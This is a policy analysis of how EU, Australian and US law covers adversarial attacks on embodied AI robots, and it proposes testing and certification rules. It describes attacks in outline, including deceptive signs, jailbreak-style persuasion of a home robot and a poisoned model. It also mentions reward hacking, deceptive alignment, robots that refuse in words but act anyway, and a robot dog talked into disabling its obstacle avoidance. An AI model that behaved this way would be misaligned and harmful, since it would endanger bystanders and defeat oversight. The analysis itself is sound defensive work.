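Failure-First is a research project that tests AI models with adversarial prompts. In March 2026 it compared 36 families of attack on embodied AI with laws in the EU, Australia and the United States, and with six international standards. It rated a family as "covered" if a rule explicitly requires testing or mitigation for it, "partially covered" if a general obligation could be interpreted to apply, "voluntary" if only non-binding guidance addresses it, and "gap" if nothing does. No family was fully covered. Three had partial coverage under the EU's AI Act, and the other 33 had no specific coverage in any jurisdiction.

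On this scale a general duty counts as partial coverage at best, whether or not it is enforceable. Even so, the figure of 33 looks too high. Failure-First itself writes that Australia's workplace duties are binding, and that a company with an unsafe AI system in a warehouse has the same legal exposure as one with an unsafe forklift. So any attack that can make a warehouse robot hit a worker should have at least partial coverage. A lack of *specific* coverage is a much weaker finding than a lack of any coverage.

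Failure-First also claims that the AI Act doesn't name the attacks rated as partially covered, including visual patches. It quotes Article 15(5) as requiring resilience to "attempted unauthorised alterations", but the official text doesn't contain those words. The European Commission's *Article 15* page shows that Article 15(5) names data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples, and requires measures against them where appropriate. A printed patch that makes a model err is an adversarial example. Failure-First counts an attack as covered when a rule explicitly requires mitigation, so by that definition patches are covered for high-risk AI. The July 2026 amendments didn't change Article 15(5). Failure-First is right that the Act doesn't prescribe a test or set a pass mark.

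Failure-First also overstates the AI Act's reach. *8 Out of 10 AI Providers Fail EU Compliance* treats embodied AI as high-risk through two separate routes, but most of the robots in the test cases probably don't qualify through either. The Act is therefore more specific than Failure-First says, but it protects people from far fewer robots. The paper's mapping also predates the July 2026 change, after which Article 15 no longer applies directly to AI that is high-risk only because of its role in machinery.

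The total depends heavily on how one groups the attacks. In Failure-First's *Six New Attack Families*, 19 families attack the model's reasoning through prompts, while sensor spoofing is a single family that spans ten kinds of sensor. Merging the prompt attacks and splitting up sensor spoofing would give a different fraction under the same laws.

Some of the 36 families don't involve an attacker. In reward hacking, a robot finds a way to score well on its performance measure without doing what its makers wanted, and Failure-First acknowledges that this needs no outside adversary. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves safely during tests and unsafely afterwards. Another family is harm that safety mechanisms themselves cause. These problems may be serious, but rules about attackers aren't meant to cover them. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes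 adversarial from non-adversarial causes of unintended outputs, and Article 15 of the Act covers errors and attacks in separate paragraphs. If a high-risk robot skipped a safety check to raise its score, the paragraph on errors would be the relevant one.

The evidence that the attacks work is also uneven. When Failure-First's list reached 36 attack families, the project still had to collect or grade results for 13 of them. One family, meant to make a robot move unsafely, has a 0% success rate in the project's tests.

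The same families look much better known when Failure-First compares them with voluntary security frameworks. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes 22 of the 36, while three automated testing tools each include three to five. (The project gives ATLAS's share as 63%, although 22 of 36 is 61%.) A catalogue imposes no duties, but a manufacturer would struggle to argue that an attack was unforeseeable if a well-known catalogue describes it. Foreseeability matters under the Machinery Regulation and in American lawsuits.

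Failure-First self-published the mapping and describes it as research analysis, not legal opinion. It discloses that Google's Gemini generated the text of an earlier set of policy reports, from February 2026, and that the frameworks proposed in them had no peer review. That disclosure doesn't cover the March mapping, which still deserves similar caution. The project also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *Introducing Structured Safety Assessments for Embodied AI* offers manufacturers tests with 200 to 500 scenarios and matches the findings to the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

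### Ratings by risk

Perlo and colleagues, who reviewed policies in the US, the EU and the UK, also have a table of coverage, but its rows are risks rather than attacks. The twelve risks range from malicious harm to job losses, and the columns are classical robots, autonomous vehicles and virtual agents. For each combination, they judge whether existing policies give high coverage, partial coverage that probably needs significant adjustment, or very little coverage. Malicious harm has at least partial coverage in all three columns. Economic risks, such as the concentration of power, and people's emotional attachment to robots have the least coverage.

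It is hard to judge from this how well the rules cover particular attacks, because the row for malicious harm combines intrusions, jailbreaks and deceptive scenes. Rules that dealt well with stolen passwords but ignored printed signs could get the same rating as rules that dealt moderately with both. The table also has no column for embodied AI as such. A humanoid has a body like a classical robot's and software like a virtual agent's, but you can't add the two ratings together, because the rules for robot bodies may be written for predictable software and the rules for software agents may be written for systems without a body.

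The table is still evidence against the claim that no existing rules apply. Elsewhere in the paper, Perlo and colleagues write of an "alarming policy vacuum" on the safety of embodied AI. Their ratings fit better with the abstract of the published version, *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action*, where Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe existing policies as insufficient.

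### The five test cases

In the table below, "name" means the rule names or clearly describes the attack, "duty" means a binding duty covers it, and "authority" means a regulator can act on it. A question mark means the answer is disputed. Test methods have their own column because their existence depends more on the attack than on the law. EU product safety law here means the Machinery Regulation or, if the home robot counts as a household appliance, the General Product Safety Regulation. The table treats every rule as if it already applied in full.

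| Test case | EU product safety law | Cyber Resilience Act | Article 15 of the AI Act, or matching machinery requirements | Australian workplace law | Recognised test method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth takeover | Name, duty, authority | Name, duty, authority | Name | Duty, authority | Yes, for common flaws |
| Printed sign | Duty?, authority | Duty?, authority? | Name | Duty, authority | No |
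| Patterned vest | Duty, authority | Duty?, authority? | Name, duty?, authority? | Duty, authority | No |
| Persuaded home robot | Duty, authority | Duty?, authority? | Name? | None | No |
| Poisoned model | Name?, duty, authority | None for this company | Name | Duty, authority | No |

Under product safety law, lawyers can argue about whether "malicious attempts" include printed signs, but an authority can act anyway because the robot presents a risk to people. For the poisoned model, it is unclear whether "corruption" includes tampering before the company downloaded the software. The duty to prevent dangerous errors in the control system applies either way.

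Most of the uncertainty about what the Cyber Resilience Act covers comes from the dispute over whether a deceivable model has a vulnerability. Forkast, a news site, reads the Act's reporting duty narrowly. It says a manufacturer could file a clean report about a product whose AI agent had drifted from its goals or gained access to resources without permission. That reading is plausible for an agent that misbehaves by itself, but it doesn't settle the case of the sign, where an attacker exploits a specific weakness.

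Article 15 of the AI Act names four of the five attacks fairly clearly, but it imposes a duty in at most one case, the vest. The Act therefore offers almost no protection for these particular robots, even though anyone who searched legislation only for the names of attacks would conclude that it offers the best protection.

The Product Liability Directive isn't in the table because it leaves enforcement to injured people and the courts. UN Regulation No. 155 isn't there either, because none of the five robots is a road vehicle under that regulation.

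Only the Bluetooth takeover has a recognised test method. Security testers know how to look for missing authentication and exposed keys, and standards such as IEC 62443 set out what manufacturers should check. One of the standards Failure-First examined, the ISO/IEC 24029 series, does cover the robustness of neural networks and includes mathematical methods for checking it. These typically show that small changes to an input leave the output stable. A garish vest is a large change in one part of the image, so passing such a check wouldn't show that the camera can detect the person wearing it.

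### From "no rule names it" to "it is unregulated"

Wedd (2026), in *Quantifying the Governance Lag*, a Failure-First working paper, argues from prompt injection. Researchers documented this attack in September 2022. By March 2026, Wedd writes, no jurisdiction had enacted and enforced a law that specifically required technical protection against it before deployment. He therefore puts the lag between the problem and its regulation at more than 40 months and still growing. His formula is

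lag = (F − D) + (N − F) + (E − N),

where D is the date when somebody first documented the problem, F the date of the first non-binding framework, N the date of a law and E the date when authorities could enforce it. F and N cancel out, which leaves E − D. The result depends entirely on which law you accept for E. If it has to mention prompt injection, the lag is endless wherever lawmakers rely on general duties, however strictly authorities enforce them.

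*Zero of 36* uses a different endpoint, the first regulatory framework that addresses prompt injection, and gives the lag as 1,421 days. Counted from mid-September 2022, that period ends in early August 2026, when the AI Act's high-risk rules were then due to apply. Failure-First seems to have accepted the AI Act's general wording as addressing prompt injection for this calculation.

An attack that no rule names is unregulated only if general duties don't count, and Failure-First is inconsistent about whether they do. In *8 Out of 10 AI Providers Fail EU Compliance*, it argues that the AI Act's duty to manage foreseeable misuse already covers adversarial prompting, because so many people have published examples. Elsewhere it warns of a "triple compliance burden" for VLA robots sold in the EU, which implies that those robots are regulated.

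The main counterargument is technology neutrality, the view that a law should state what a product must achieve without naming current technology. A rule that robots must not injure people in traffic still applies when someone invents a new kind of sign. In an example from Wedd's own comparison with aviation, authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX about four and a half months after its first fatal crash. They didn't need a rule that named MCAS, the flight-control software involved, because they already had general powers over unsafe aircraft.

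Lists of attacks also go out of date quickly. Failure-First's list grew from 30 attack families to 36. Wedd warns that a law that takes 24 months to address a failure will probably regulate an obsolete design. Accordingly, Failure-First doesn't ask legislators to write a rule for each family. A list can also weaken a legal duty, since a manufacturer may argue that lawmakers meant to exclude whatever they left out.

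Article 15(5) of the AI Act doesn't mention prompt injection by name, so it was already incomplete as a list of attack names when the Act became law in 2024. But it describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model make a mistake, which is broad enough to cover a sign that tells a delivery robot to cross the road.

A legislature can also ban a harm without listing the methods of causing it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which moved machinery out of Article 15's direct scope, bans certain AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies from December 2026 and covers systems whose makers didn't intend this use but failed to take reasonable measures against it. It lists no jailbreak techniques, but under the preamble those measures must take account of foreseeable ways around them, so a provider can't ignore jailbreaks.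 No comparable EU rule requires a home robot to keep refusing to hurt people when a user presents the request as a film scene, so that case is left to the general duty to sell safe products.

### A duty without a test

A general duty can be binding and still fail to stop a dangerous product from going on sale if nobody knows how to check for the danger. The 737 MAX also illustrates this weakness. It had passed certification, but 346 people died in two crashes before authorities grounded it. Failure-First makes the same point about Australian workplace law, where it says the duty exists but the means to fulfill it do not.

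For most robots, only the manufacturer checks the product before sale. Suppose it tests a delivery robot with five deceptive signs, sees no accident and writes "resistant to deceptive signs" in the technical file. An authority reviewing the file might suspect that five signs were too few, but it would have no accepted minimum to apply. AI Frontiers' *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* raises a similar problem for home robots. Despite its title, much of its argument concerns incomplete technical standards and unclear liability rather than an absence of duties.

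The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI, partly because standards were late. Perlo and colleagues also find few benchmarks for embodied AI, and they list resistance to jailbreaks among the things evaluations could measure.

Naming more attacks wouldn't solve this. The law firm Lewis Silkin observes that Article 15(5) lists attacks on AI but does little to explain them. The published scope of iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, the draft standard meant to fill in the details, repeats the Act's list almost word for word. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests that good ones don't yet exist.

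A test also has to examine the robot's planned actions and the version of the model it runs. In half of Failure-First's evaluations of embodied AI, the model produced cautious text but its planned action stayed the same. An inspector who read only the text would pass such a robot. The project also compared 100 pairs of models and found that safety was significantly worse after modification in 25 of them, so a good result for a base model may not apply to the robot built on it. Failure-First published these findings itself, but the first agrees with other research on robots that verbally refuse a request and then carry it out.

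An authority also couldn't base a pass mark on a test with so few attempts as one of Failure-First's preliminary tests, in which an attack that gradually increased pressure on a model succeeded in 4 of 6 attempts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 30% to 90%, which is too wide to tell whether the attack works occasionally or nearly always.

Still, the objection applies less to some attacks than to others, because an inspector can sometimes test the protection instead of the model. For the delivery robot, the inspector could put up a sign, move a dummy cyclist along the road and see whether the robot waits. If the robot detects traffic by radar, and no instruction can override the radar, the wording of the sign hardly matters. Similarly, the pattern on the vest hardly matters if the robot detects people with a laser scanner.

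The persuaded home robot is much harder to test, since an owner can invent any number of stories and the robot has to come close to people to be useful. The packing robot with the poisoned model is also hard to test. An inspector can check its guard and force limit, but if it has neither, testing a thousand objects on the bench won't rule out that an untested one, such as a blue mug, triggers the attack.

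## What a targeted framework would need

Under existing rules, how a robot maker bought a camera can determine whether anyone outside the company examines it. The rules also require resistance to attack without specifying the attacker, and a maker can record a pass after a handful of easy trials. A targeted framework would have to correct these faults, but it wouldn't have to list every attack that works on a robot.

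### Which robots and which attackers

The framework's scope should depend on how badly a machine could hurt people. Two current tests have little to do with that. A humanoid that folds laundry may be exempt from the Machinery Regulation as a household appliance, and the American ban on foreign robots depends largely on the cost of their parts.

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND report by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), proposes restrictions based on what a robot can do and where it works. A robot vacuum would face few rules in most homes and offices, more near vulnerable people, and a ban at a few sites such as military command centres. The report also borrows the principle of "least functionality" from cybersecurity, under which a robot should have only the hardware and software its task requires. For example, an attacker can't make a robot that guides visitors pick up a knife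 if it has no hands.

Part of this is easy to measure. A machine of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². A 4 kg vacuum at 0.3 metres per second has 0.18 joules, while a 40 kg delivery robot at 6 km/h has about 56 joules, roughly 300 times as much. An energy threshold would sensibly separate the two, but it would miss other dangers. The delivery robot can injure a cyclist just by being in the way, and a slow arm can cut someone if it holds a knife. The scope should therefore also depend on whether the robot can pick things up and whether it can enter places where its mere presence is dangerous.

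The framework also needs a threat model that states what access the attacker has. Huang and colleagues' attack on one robot-arm model worked far less often when they didn't have a full copy of the model. Without a threat model, a manufacturer could test only the attack without a full copy and report the lower success rate.

| Attacker's access | What the attacker can do | Test case |
|---|---|---|
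| Bystander | Put up signs, wear patterns, speak near the robot | Printed sign, patterned vest |
| User | Give the robot instructions and keep rewording them | Persuaded home robot |
| Connected outsider | Reach its radio, network or cloud account | Bluetooth takeover |
| Supplier | Change the model, its training data or an update | Poisoned model |

A robot on a public pavement should have to withstand all four levels, but one in a locked packing room may need less protection against bystanders. The threat model should also assume that attackers can practise their attacks beforehand, because anyone can buy a robot on general sale or download the public model it was built from.

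### Tests of movement and limits outside the model

Failure-First argues that regulations should state whether a safety test examines the model's text, its planned actions or the physical consequences, because companies will otherwise choose text, which is cheapest to test. This is a good rule for robots because their words and actions can differ.

Physical trials are slow, so a manufacturer could check thousands of planned actions in simulation and repeat a sample on the real machine. The physical trials are still needed because models trained in simulation often behave differently in the real world, a problem Perlo and colleagues call the "reality gap".

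The Machinery Regulation makes the manufacturer assess the whole machine, so Failure-First also goes too far in claiming that every major framework assumes safe components add up to a safe system. The criticism is fairer when applied to outside examination, since a notified body may examine only the learned safety system and not the VLA beside it.

A test of the whole robot also counts the protections a maker builds outside the model. The World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world* calls for hardware-enforced limits and mechanical overrides that work independently of the AI, and Barez proposes much the same. Vermeer and colleagues suggest limits on speed, range of motion and torque. A housekeeping robot would move slowly, for example, and a care robot would grip too weakly to pinch someone while lifting them. The framework should not allow the model or the user to loosen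 these limits, because Robey and colleagues got a robot dog to switch off its own obstacle avoidance by asking it to.

Limits on where a robot may go are harder to enforce, since the robot has to know where it is. Vermeer and colleagues propose radio emitters that warn robots to keep away from people or sensitive sites. However, an attacker could use a counterfeit emitter to herd or trap robots. The robot should therefore treat such signals only as a reason to slow down or stay out, never as permission to enter or speed up. Even then, a false warning could strand a robot in the middle of a road.

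Robots also need a plan for failure. Vermeer and colleagues propose that a malfunctioning robot avoid people first and critical infrastructure second, then move to a safe place to shut down. That works if a wheel motor fails, but a robot that can't detect people can't reliably avoid them, so it needs a second sensor or has to stop where it is.

### What 300 safe trials show

Perlo and colleagues observe that repeatable, exhaustive tests don't suit robots in changing surroundings, and that developers increasingly rely on statistics instead. Suppose an authority requires 300 trials of a delivery robot. Testers put up a sign and move a dummy cyclist along the road each time, and in all 300 trials the robot stays out of the cyclist's path.

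Let p be the chance of an unsafe action in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no unsafe action in all 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The bound is therefore just under 1%. A robot that acts unsafely in 1% of such situations would have only about a 5% chance of passing. In general, the bound after n trials without a failure is about 3/n.

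A rate of 1% may be too high. At that rate, a robot that met 50 such situations a day would drive into someone's path every two days on average. To lower the bound to 0.01%, the testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. At two minutes each, those trials would take 1,000 hours, compared with 10 hours for 300 trials.

The test can also fail a fairly good robot. A robot with a true unsafe-action rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of at least one unsafe action in 300 trials. The authority could allow for this by deciding beforehand to permit one failure in a longer series. One failure in about 473 trials gives the same 1% bound.

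The trials also have to be independent, and ten trials with the same sign may not be. If the testers use 30 signs ten times each and the result depends entirely on the sign, they have only 30 independent observations, and the bound is about 9.5%.

### Why an attacker can beat the statistics

The 1% bound applies only to situations like the ones the testers sampled. An attacker doesn't pick signs at random.

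Suppose there are 1,000 plausible designs for a sign, and five of them always send the robot into the road. A randomly chosen design works 0.5% of the time, so the robot meets the 1% standard. If the testers try 300 different designs, they have about a 17% chance of missing all five. An attacker who buys the same robot and tries the designs in random order in a private yard will need about 167 attempts on average to find one that works, and can then use it on a street, where it will work every time.

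More random trials would help with this small set of designs, but a real sign can vary almost endlessly in wording, colour and position. In experiments by Robey and colleagues, robots that refused a direct request complied when the researchers reworded it. A test with only direct requests would have recorded those robots as safe.

Authorities therefore also need red-team testing, in which people search for attacks as a real attacker would. For the delivery robot, the requirement could work like this:

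1. An independent laboratory runs the 300 random trials.
2. A red team gets a robot, everything an outsider could learn about its model, and 20 working days to find a sign that makes it drive in front of the dummy.
3. The team repeats any success in other places and light, to check that it wasn't luck.
4. The robot fails if a repeatable attack still sends it into the cyclist's path. It can pass if the sign fools the model but a radar makes the robot wait.
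5. If the maker changes the robot after a failure, the team searches again instead of just retrying the old signs.

A red team can show that an attack exists and roughly how much work it takes to find. If the team finds nothing, the result shows only that this team, with this access, found no attack in 20 days. It doesn't prove that the robot is safe or put an upper bound on its failure rate. The result also depends on the team's skill, so an authority could check the laboratories by giving each one a reference robot with ten planted weaknesses. A team that finds only three of them should not certify robots.

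Red teams are less useful against a poisoned model, because its trigger could be any object, word or arm position. For the packing robot, the money is probably better spent on checking where the model came from and limiting the arm's force.

### Records, reports and a lead authority

Investigators can't learn from an attack if the robot kept no record of it. Social Europe gives the example of a forklift whose automatic brake doesn't engage when a worker steps out. Without a log, nobody could tell whether the cause was a sensor, poor training data or the model.

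Perlo and colleagues want robots to carry "black boxes" that save sensor data and, if possible, the system's reasoning from the minutes before an accident. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires certain data to be kept for a year, and the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. Perlo and colleagues call these rules contradictory, but a manufacturer can satisfy both by keeping the data for a year. The bigger problem is that the Machinery Regulation's duty covers only some machines and ends well before an injured person's deadline to sue.

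The framework could let a robot overwrite its ordinary recordings quickly but have it save the few minutes before a collision, an emergency stop or an unexpected movement. The record should include the model version and the planned movement. Five minutes from four cameras at 5 megabits per second each takes up only about 750 megabytes, so storing it costs little. Privacy is a more serious objection. Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that the recordings would give thieves another target, so a home robot should encrypt them and release them only for an investigation.

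Makers should have to report what the robot did, whether or not the cause counts as a vulnerability or an attack. Otherwise, a company that interprets "vulnerability" narrowly could choose not to report a sign that sent its robot into traffic. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Commission's July guidance on that Act isn't binding, but that authorities are expected to use it to interpret the rules consistently. Adding an example about deceptive signs to such guidance could improve reporting without a new law.

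A targeted framework would also need someone to receive the reports. Vermeer and colleagues want dedicated institutions and offer American aviation bodies as an imperfect precedent. That precedent is useful partly because the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but doesn't approve aircraft, so it has no approval of its own to defend. A lead authority for robots could take in every report, decide which regulator acts on it and keep a shared list of attacks, without replacing existing regulators.

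The authority would also need a single company to contact. Perlo and colleagues point to the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which makes an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or fleet operator, legally responsible while a vehicle drives itself. A robot's body, model and updates can come from three different companies, so a similar rule could make one of them responsible for logs, reports and fixes.

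### Security updates for a robot that has already passed

If a researcher publishes a sign that fools a delivery robot, the robot's maker should respond within days. But if the maker retrains the model, the robots in use no longer match the version the laboratory examined. EU laws require a new assessment after a **substantial modification**, but each law sets a different threshold for what counts as one.

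According to the component supplier item, a modification is substantial under the Machinery Regulation if the manufacturer didn't foresee it and it creates new safety risks or increases existing ones. The official definition is narrower, because the risk must also call for new protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or for measures to keep the machine stable or strong. The old directive gave little guidance on what counted as substantial, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*. The new definition is clearer, but it fits a worker who bolts a faster motor onto a machine better than a maker who retrains a VLA. The maker can argue that it planned the updates, or that the retrained robot needs no new guard.

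Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a change to a product is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with security requirements or its intended purpose. OSADL (2026), an association for open-source software in industry, explains that a security update isn't substantial if it lowers the risk and leaves the purpose unchanged. An update that adds features can be substantial, whether or not it is combined with a security update, according to the copy of the Act on SpringLex (2024). A maker therefore can't avoid this test by bundling a function for taking spoken directions from strangers with a Bluetooth patch.

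According to Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the Commission's draft guidance focused on whether a software update introduces new threat vectors or materially alters existing attack scenarios. As with cars, this is much easier to determine for a Bluetooth patch than for a retrained model, which someone has to test first.

The AI Act has a more suitable rule for systems that keep learning. Changes the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. But that rule isn't among the provisions the Commission's new machinery requirements must reflect, so it may not carry over to robots.

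There are at least four ways to reconcile fast fixes with certification.

| Approach | How soon a retrained model can reach robots | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt every security update | Within days | The new model may be worse in other situations |
| Reassess every new model | After weeks or months | Attackers can use the known weakness meanwhile |
| Approve a plan for changes in advance | Within days, if the change fits the plan | Nobody can plan for every kind of fix |
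| Certify the independent limits separately | Within days, if the limits stay the same | Some harmful actions stay within the limits |

The best solution for the delivery robot combines the last two. The laboratory certifies the radar, the brakes and the speed limit as a unit that the model can't override. It also approves a plan that lets the maker update the model if the retrained version passes the 300 trials and a further search by a red team. The trials take only ten hours, but the search takes longer, so the maker can lower the robot's speed near roads in the meantime. A change to the radar or the limits would need a new assessment. American law already allows approved change plans for medical devices.

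Relying on force limits works less well for a home robot that has been persuaded to hurt someone, since a gentle shove to a person on a step stays within most limits. The plan for that robot would need stricter tests of the model itself, and updates would take longer.

Vermeer and colleagues suggest that robots accept updates only while at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. This would prevent an update from going wrong mid-task and make it harder to inject malicious code by radio. But a wired connection doesn't help if someone has stolen the key that proves an update is genuine. A robot that rarely visits an authorised station would also wait longer for an urgent fix.

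### Four sets of proposals

Perlo and colleagues make the broadest proposal. They want national bodies to certify robots before deployment, with stricter tests for an autonomous limousine than for a toy. Each robot would have a "model card" that describes its training, safety results and intended surroundings, and auditors would check the companies. As a stricter option, governments could allow only robots that their makers had quantitatively proven safe. Such proof is realistic for a speed limiter but not yet for a VLA in a kitchen, because it depends on assumptions about what the sensors detect.

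Failure-First concentrates on testing. It proposes mandatory adversarial tests for high-risk robots, a review of the test methods every two or three years, and similar rules across countries so that manufacturers can't design for the least demanding ones. The regular review is the best answer to the objection that legislators would set rules before test methods mature. Failure-First calls this a sunset clause, but if a method expired and the review ran late, no test would be in force. The old method should stay in force until a new one replaces it.

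Vermeer and colleagues worry most about a hostile state or a future AI taking over large numbers of robots. One of their options is to ban robot controllers that use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. None of the five test cases requires AI that capable, so the ban would not prevent any of them. An inspector would also have trouble deciding whether a model counted as AGI. They admit that bans are hard to enforce and that most restrictions would have an economic cost. Their options also include limits on speed and force, which are more useful here.

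The World Economic Forum's approach combines independent hardware limits, standards that require resistance to attack, continuous monitoring, and stress tests. The Forum counts more than 30 safety and cybersecurity standards that apply to robots and other embodied AI, most of them written for predictable systems. It doesn't explain what a robot would have to do to pass.

| Proposal | Who would test | Who would pay | Evidence behind it |
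|---|---|---|---|
| Perlo and colleagues | A national laboratory or private bodies | Not settled | A review of risks and policies in the US, EU and UK |
| Failure-First | Not specified | Not specified | Its own tests of 207 models, which it published itself |
| Vermeer and colleagues | Regulators with new testing capacity | Not settled | Scenarios and comparisons with other industries, but no robot experiments |
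| World Economic Forum | Organisations would monitor and stress-test their own systems | It wants more investment in safety but names no payer | Hypothetical cases and earlier research on vehicles |

The organisations' interests also differ. Failure-First sells robot assessments, so it would benefit from mandatory tests. The RAND programme gets some of its funding from philanthropic donors, several of them known for funding work on catastrophic AI risk. RAND states that these donors have no influence on its findings.

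The proposals agree most on tests that include deliberate attacks and on protection that doesn't depend on the model alone. The experiments support both fairly well, but there is much less evidence that any particular certification scheme would reduce injuries, because nobody has tried one on these robots.

### Who should pay for the tests

In the EU, a manufacturer that needs a notified body pays that body's fees and passes the cost on to buyers. Suppose the random trials and the red team together cost €60,000. A company that sells 10,000 robots would add €6 to the price of each, while one that sells 50 would add €1,200. This is a serious objection because small and medium-sized firms make up 98% of the machinery sector, according to iTeh Standards. It also reports that the Machinery Regulation encourages notified bodies to adjust their fees for these firms.

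A small company's robot can injure someone as badly as a large company's, so relief for small companies should reduce the cost of testing without lowering the level of safety. Governments could pay for shared test sites and reference robots. A small maker could also buy a radar and brake unit that had already passed, and test only how the unit works in its own robot. If it trains a base model further, it shouldn't rely in the same way on the base model's earlier tests, because further training can remove safe behaviour.

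Perlo and colleagues consider whether the market could make robots resistant to attack without regulation, as when Apple made privacy a selling point. They doubt it, because companies also race to sell first. Buyers would struggle to compare robots' resistance to attack unless the makers used the same test.

### Three ways to make it law

The EU's quickest route is to write detailed requirements into the delegated acts that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. This would address the European Parliament's complaint about duplication better than a new law would. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) reports that Parliament had argued that another layer of AI rules on regulated products would create burdensome duplication and costs, and that it preferred AI requirements within sector laws.

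The timetable is tight. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that period by two months. To allow for the full four months, the Commission would have to adopt the requirements by early April 2028, and manufacturers need time to prepare before the requirements apply. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that, until new standards exist, manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and should follow the state of science to avoid liability.

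EU countries could use that time to develop test methods. The same amendments let them permit real-world trials of high-risk AI in machinery under national frameworks, but they must first notify the Commission of those frameworks. Regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test programmes, will be available for this AI only once machinery law contains the new requirements.

The delegated acts should write the main duties into the Regulation itself: a stated threat model, movement tests, independent limits and logs. Trade unionists writing in Social Europe argue that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee. They are right about the duties, but standards should set the number of trials and the red team's budget, because standards are easier to revise than the law.

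The main weakness of this route is that the new requirements will cover only AI that counts as high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. They usually wouldn't cover the sign-reading model or the poisoned VLA. The Commission could partly fix this with a second delegated act that requires outside assessment of robots that use learned control to move near people. A VLA in such a robot would then meet both conditions for high-risk AI if its failure would endanger people. But the Commission would first have to show that these robots pose a serious inherent risk, and it still couldn't include household appliances, create a lead authority or impose duties on a separate model supplier.

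A separate law for embodied AI could do all of that. It could cover the same humanoid in a factory and a kitchen, and name one company responsible for it. However, the Machinery Regulation, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, applies only from January 2027. On the same timetable, a law proposed now would apply in about 2032. It would also overlap with at least four existing EU laws unless the legislature amended them at the same time.

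Sector rules are the best option for robots that closely resemble something an authority already approves. A vehicle authority knows how to judge a delivery robot at a junction and could adapt its audits and threat list. But a humanoid that works in a shop, a hospital and a home would fall under several authorities, each of which might require its own tests. To cover such robots under sector rules, the authorities would need to share a test method and agree to accept each other's results.

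Some opponents would object that all three routes hurt competitiveness. Mondaq's *The Council And Parliament Agree To Slim Down And Delay Parts* cites Mario Draghi's 2024 report, which found that the tech sector largely explains the productivity gap between the EU and the US and that only four of the world's top 50 tech companies are European. Those figures don't show that safety tests put Europe behind. Imported robots would also have to pass the tests before sale in the EU, so European makers wouldn't be at a disadvantage at home, but they could be abroad, where a competitor might sell an untested robot for less. Countries could reduce that disadvantage by accepting the same test results, though they would first have to agree on the methods.

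In the EU, the delegated acts are the best place to start, and a law for home robots and model suppliers could follow if the gaps prove serious. The United States has no general machinery law to amend, but Congress could give one agency responsibility for robots that no sector's rules cover. Perlo and colleagues suggest that NIST's risk management framework could be a starting point for certification across agencies. That framework is voluntary, so Congress would still have to make the tests compulsory.
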